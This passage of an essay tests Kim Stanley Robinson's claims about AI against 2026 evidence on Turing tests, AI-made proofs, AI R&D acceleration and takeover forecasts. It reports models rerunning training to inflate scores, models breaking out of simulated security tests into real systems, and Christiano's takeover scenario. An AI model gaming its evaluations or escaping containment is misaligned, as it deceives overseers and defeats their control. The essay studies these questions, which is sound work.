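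Later in the interview, Robinson discussed actor-network theory, associated with the sociologist Bruno Latour, which counts non-human things among the forces that shape what people do. Critics object that a mountain range or a microbe has no will. Robinson answered that the bacteria in our guts may lack conscious decisiveness, but we can't live without them, so "agency might not be the most important thing". He didn't connect this to AI, but if he is right, showing that language models aren't sentient doesn't settle how much they will shape history.

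### Changes of subject and changes of mind

When Robinson changes his mind, he usually says so. He acknowledged a change of mind about star travel, crediting his wife, and another about climate interventions in a conversation with Matey. He argued that these interventions were a moral hazard in the 1990s, because they gave polluters an excuse, but have become a practical necessity. He also told Matey that "the proper answer in 2021 might not be the proper answer in 2026".

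He has announced nothing like that about AI. He has admitted to being surprised by what language models can do, which is a real softening from 2015, when he called computers very fast adding machines. But in the interviews since ChatGPT described here, he neither repeats nor retracts his denial of the Singularity, probably because nobody asked. Ford questioned him at a transhumanist conference, while his later hosts mostly wanted to talk about climate and utopia. His talk of limits in August 2026 suggests that he would still deny it, but this is an inference. He also hasn't returned to his claim that talking computers would be badly placed to act in the world.

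Robinson told Haeselin, in the exchange that e-flux reproduces, that humans rather than machines would remain responsible for history, but since 2024 he has worried about which humans will be in control. When Lipschutz gave him a chance to repeat the earlier claim, he said he was confused and soon turned to the AI bubble.

| Subject | Before ChatGPT (2012–2019) | Since ChatGPT (2023–2026) | Change |
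|---|---|---|---|
| The Singularity | "There will be no Singularity" | No remark on record | Subject dropped |
| Imitation of humans | Machines might pass the Turing test, but it is a low bar | They will pass for a while, then give themselves away (2023); AI prose is the lowest common denominator (2026) | Repeated, with a forecast added |
| Consciousness | Talking computers won't be conscious as human brains are | Language models are "not sentient" (2026) | Repeated |
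| Machine motives | Self-improving machines would probably ignore us (2012, paraphrase) | Chatbots echo our stories and want nothing (2023) | Different machine, so no clear change |
| Usefulness | Talking computers "will still be tools" | AI could help citizens draft policy (2024, paraphrase); it does surprising things but is hitting limits (2026) | Softened |
| Who controls the technology | Humans remain "the responsible parties" | Powerful people could pervert it (2024); promoters are inflating a bubble (2026) | New subject: which humans |

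## Robinson's claims tested against AI in late 2026

Four of Robinson's claims about AI are definite enough to test, though he has never set out his views as a list of forecasts. He expects machines to pass for human and then reveal that they are machines. He thinks language models average what people have written, that self-improvement depends on too many uncertain conditions being met, and that machines want nothing and humans will keep running the world. The claim about passing for human has held up best, and the claim about averaging has held up worst.

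### Passing for human

Robinson predicted in 2023 that chatbots would pass the Turing test "for a while" before people could tell they were machines. If he was right, judges who can't identify the machine in a short conversation should be able to in one that lasts several hours.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges exchange messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. Guessing would pick the program half the time. Judges took Meta's Llama 3.1 for the human 56% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time. Their answers were therefore correct only 27% of the time against GPT-4.5, below Turing's threshold of 70%.

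Both models had instructions to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5's score dropped to 36%. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model that also had no character to play, scored 21%, slightly worse than ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns people's statements into questions.

A later study, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), reports that a language model also passed the Turing test in Finnish, a harder language for a model because there is less everyday Finnish to train on. It notes that the earlier successes were all in English, with American participants and elaborate prompts. It also cites Temtsin and colleagues (2025), who followed Turing's instructions more closely and found that all but one of their participants spotted the machine. But that machine was GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4.5.

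Five minutes is well within "a while", so these results confirm the first half of Robinson's forecast but offer little evidence about the second. The need for a script also supports his view, because most judges can identify a model without one within minutes. But a swindler can write a script as easily as a researcher can, so this weakness won't protect many people.

Language models solved the Winograd schema, the pronoun puzzle that Robinson mentioned in 2015, much earlier. By 2019 they were getting about 90% of the standard collection right, but few researchers concluded that machines now had common sense. Even this test proved to be a low bar, a possibility Robinson had raised.

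### Averages and new mathematics

If language models only average existing text, they shouldn't be able to produce anything true and important that is missing from it. Mathematics is a good place to test this, because a proof of a famous open problem can't be in the training data, and a computer can verify it line by line.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results that its AI had produced. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson described them the next day in *The Mathocalypse*. The most personal for him was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward proving for as long as he had known her (Aaronson, 2026).

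The conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002, is about following rules that conflict. Suppose a thousand party guests must each wear one of a hundred colours. The host has a long list of rules, each linking two guests so that one's colour determines the other's. For example, if Ann wears red, Ben must wear green, and if she wears blue, he must wear yellow. If all the rules can hold at once, the host can easily find colours that work. He picks a colour for Ann, follows the rules from guest to guest, and tries another colour for her if the rules clash.

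Now suppose that one rule in a hundred is wrong and the host doesn't know which. Each bad rule gives somebody the wrong colour, and the mistake spreads to everyone further along the chain. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, no fast method can even tell a list where 99% of the rules can hold from one where at most 1% can, unless fast methods also exist for a huge family of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard.

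The result matters because it means many practical problems are hard too. One is splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links, and the proof implies that no fast method can guarantee more, with the same proviso.

Moshkovitz texted Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a way of spreading information out so that a few spot checks reveal errors. Earlier work on this conjecture had relied on a handful of familiar codes, and she called this one "some alien craziness". The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. According to Aaronson, almost no human had understood any of the new proofs at that point.

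It is hard to call this averaging. In a simpler example from the same release, OpenAI's AI found a completely different method for multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers. It takes about *n*^2.25 steps, while the best method known before took about *n*^2.37. An average of the old methods could not have beaten the best of them. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson reported the proof in a post with an ironic title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). "Stochastic parrots", a dismissive phrase for language models from 2021, expresses much the same view as Robinson's "gooey amalgam".

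Robinson's description is roughly true of the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Developers then train it on problems with checkable answers and reinforce whatever reasoning led to the right ones. This second stage favors reasoning that works, which may be reasoning that people seldom or never write.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. Humans were also making progress on unique games, where three computer scientists who had heard rumours of OpenAI's proof rushed to publish a milestone of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026). Mathematicians have always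 made discoveries by joining distant ideas. A defender of Robinson could still call the Erdős result averaging because it blends existing ideas, but if averaging includes discoveries of this kind, the word no longer describes a limit on AI.

The better defence is that Robinson was mostly talking about prose. Moshkovitz found the proof "so horribly written" that she needed AI help to read it, and she found its citations often irrelevant. A badly written proof can still be correct, but no checker can verify that a novel is good, so developers can't train a model to write good novels the way they train it to write correct proofs. Robinson is wrong that these systems can only give back a mixture of what they took in, but his low opinion of their style may well be right.

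His remark that chatbots mirror our dystopias has held up better. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a proper version of the magazine experiment he suggested in 2023. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models, small by current standards, on text with different amounts of writing about how AI behaves. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made a model choose the bad option more often in test scenarios, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

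That is good evidence for Robinson's mirror, though choosing an option in a written scenario is very different from acting on it. It also undermines the comfort he drew from the idea. If stories about hostile machines make machines more hostile, the behaviour still matters, and its source is a reason to change the training.

### How many ifs are left

Autumn 2026 brought some evidence for Robinson's "too many ifs" argument and some against it. Some findings suggested that one of the conditions for self-improvement keeps failing, while others suggested that AI was already speeding up the building of AI.

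METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They had been there for eighteen days when Robinson told Lipschutz that language models were running into limits. The METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including test results for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

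The main measure is an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

A doubling may sound modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it implies something much bigger. She works at METR but was not part of this project. Her argument goes roughly like this:

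- Progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If each used to supply half, and only software has sped up, software must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
- Better software in turn needs both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the pace without extra experiments takes 3², or nine, times as much work. Doubling it takes 2², or four.
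- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of work needed keeps rising. She ends up at about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. The agreement with Cotra's model is striking, but it is weak evidence because people are poor judges of their own productivity and the model is very simple.

The public evidence has gaps, and outsiders cannot check some of the most important findings. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR reported no bottleneck to further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating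 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too.

Anthropic also warned in a stock market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Misleading investors in such a filing carries legal penalties, so the claim deserves more weight than a boast.

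Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether models could make a discovery on their own (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two leading models 3,000 hours of processor time each and no internet access. Each had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how slowly its own method ran. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

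Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their records show that they recognised this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that progress has been exceptionally fast.

This is one task with one target, and the models were already behind the newest ones when Epoch published. Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human paper in training and so weren't inventing anything. Other results point the same way. In a separate study, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents had produced. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch's own work and found that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

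METR and Epoch can both be right, because METR studied people working with AI and Epoch studied AI working alone. AI that can't run a project can still make the people running it much faster, but the work they must do themselves then limits the speed. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their own pace, the whole project can go at most ten times as fast, however fast the AI is. Good's intelligence explosion therefore requires either machines that can take over that last tenth or a human share that keeps shrinking.

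The five conditions suggested earlier as a reading of Robinson's "ifs" now look like this:

| Condition | State of the evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machines match the best human engineers | Often true where a computer can check the answer, not yet true of open-ended work |
| They can redesign themselves | They speed up human researchers a lot, but failed when Epoch left them to it |
| Each redesign makes the next at least as easy | Progress at Anthropic about doubled in a year, which is too short to show a lasting pattern |
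| Chips, energy and experiments keep up | METR saw no obvious bottleneck, but the public can't see its analysis |
| Nobody stops the process | Nobody has |

The third row matters most because it determines whether Good's loop keeps accelerating or slows down. METR's estimate is a rough first measurement of this, and so far the gains are growing. Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Robinson's S-shaped curve is the obvious reply, and one year of data can't rule it out.

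In 2012 all five conditions were speculative. By late 2026 the first two had partly come true, and companies were spending heavily to meet them fully. It is still reasonable to doubt that superintelligence will arrive next year, because several conditions remain unresolved and any of them could delay it, but the case that it will never arrive is much weaker.

### Wants and control

Robinson says that language models want nothing, and he told Haeselin that humans would remain "the responsible parties". No experiment can yet show whether a machine feels desires. Researchers can more easily study whether machines pursue goals against their makers' intentions and whether people can still stop them.

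Paul Christiano invented a standard method for training AI with human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In his definition of a takeover, which *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes, AI systems would be pursuing goals and making the decisions as humans do now, and anyone who tried to stop them, even the American president, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who founded the lectures, gave a similarly bleak message, as *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports.

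Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, he put the chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at one in three if nobody slows down (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). Together, these estimates suggest that he sees roughly a 30% chance of disaster if such a machine arrives that soon. They are one expert's judgements, not measurements, but he knows the technology far better than Robinson does.

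Christiano doesn't mention consciousness in his definition. A chess program finds a way to take your queen without feeling any desire for it, and if you block one attack, it looks for another. A system pursues a goal in this sense if it keeps choosing actions that lead to the same result and changes them when something gets in the way. Epoch's two models did this on a small scale when honest work failed to raise their scores.

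Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago, sceptical computer scientists named the warning signs that would change their minds: AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving famous mathematical problems. Both have now happened, and he is scornful of people who respond by picking new signs. He is right that the absence of these signs is no longer an excuse for ignoring the subject. But neither development amounts to a takeover, and people have not lost control of human affairs to a machine. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated research with the models of July 2026 was low.

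Researchers who take AI's abilities seriously have made the most developed case for something like Robinson's view. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, and objected to treating it as a separate and possibly superintelligent species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect rapid progress to continue but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society.

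Their example is medicine, where AI may find new drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does when success is easy to check and how well it does on open-ended work. That fits the evidence well, since AI has solved famous problems in mathematics but still can't be trusted with a research project.

Their argument is strong for anything that needs people's cooperation. A hospital has to approve a drug before patients can take it, and a court can refuse a machine's advice. The argument is weaker against a takeover, because a system that breaks into computers doesn't need anyone to adopt it. Institutions could still slow a takeover, since the Earth can't be controlled from one place as Ship controlled the starship in *Aurora*. Kapoor and colleagues want to keep it that way by making society more resilient, which they call the most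 neglected defence. They don't claim that a takeover is impossible.

People might also give up control without resisting, by handing machines one decision after another because the machines are faster and cheaper. Slow institutions delay this too, but competition between companies and between armies speeds it up. Robinson's forecast that humans will stay in charge still holds in December 2026. Experts who follow the field disagree about whether it will hold for the next three years, and he has offered no argument that would settle the disagreement.

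The moral half of his claim is much easier to defend. People who build a machine they can't control are responsible for what it does, just as a captain who leaves the wheel is to blame if the ship hits a rock. This holds whether or not the machine is conscious and whether or not anyone can still switch it off. Robinson's phrase "responsible parties" could therefore be right about blame even if humans no longer decide anything.
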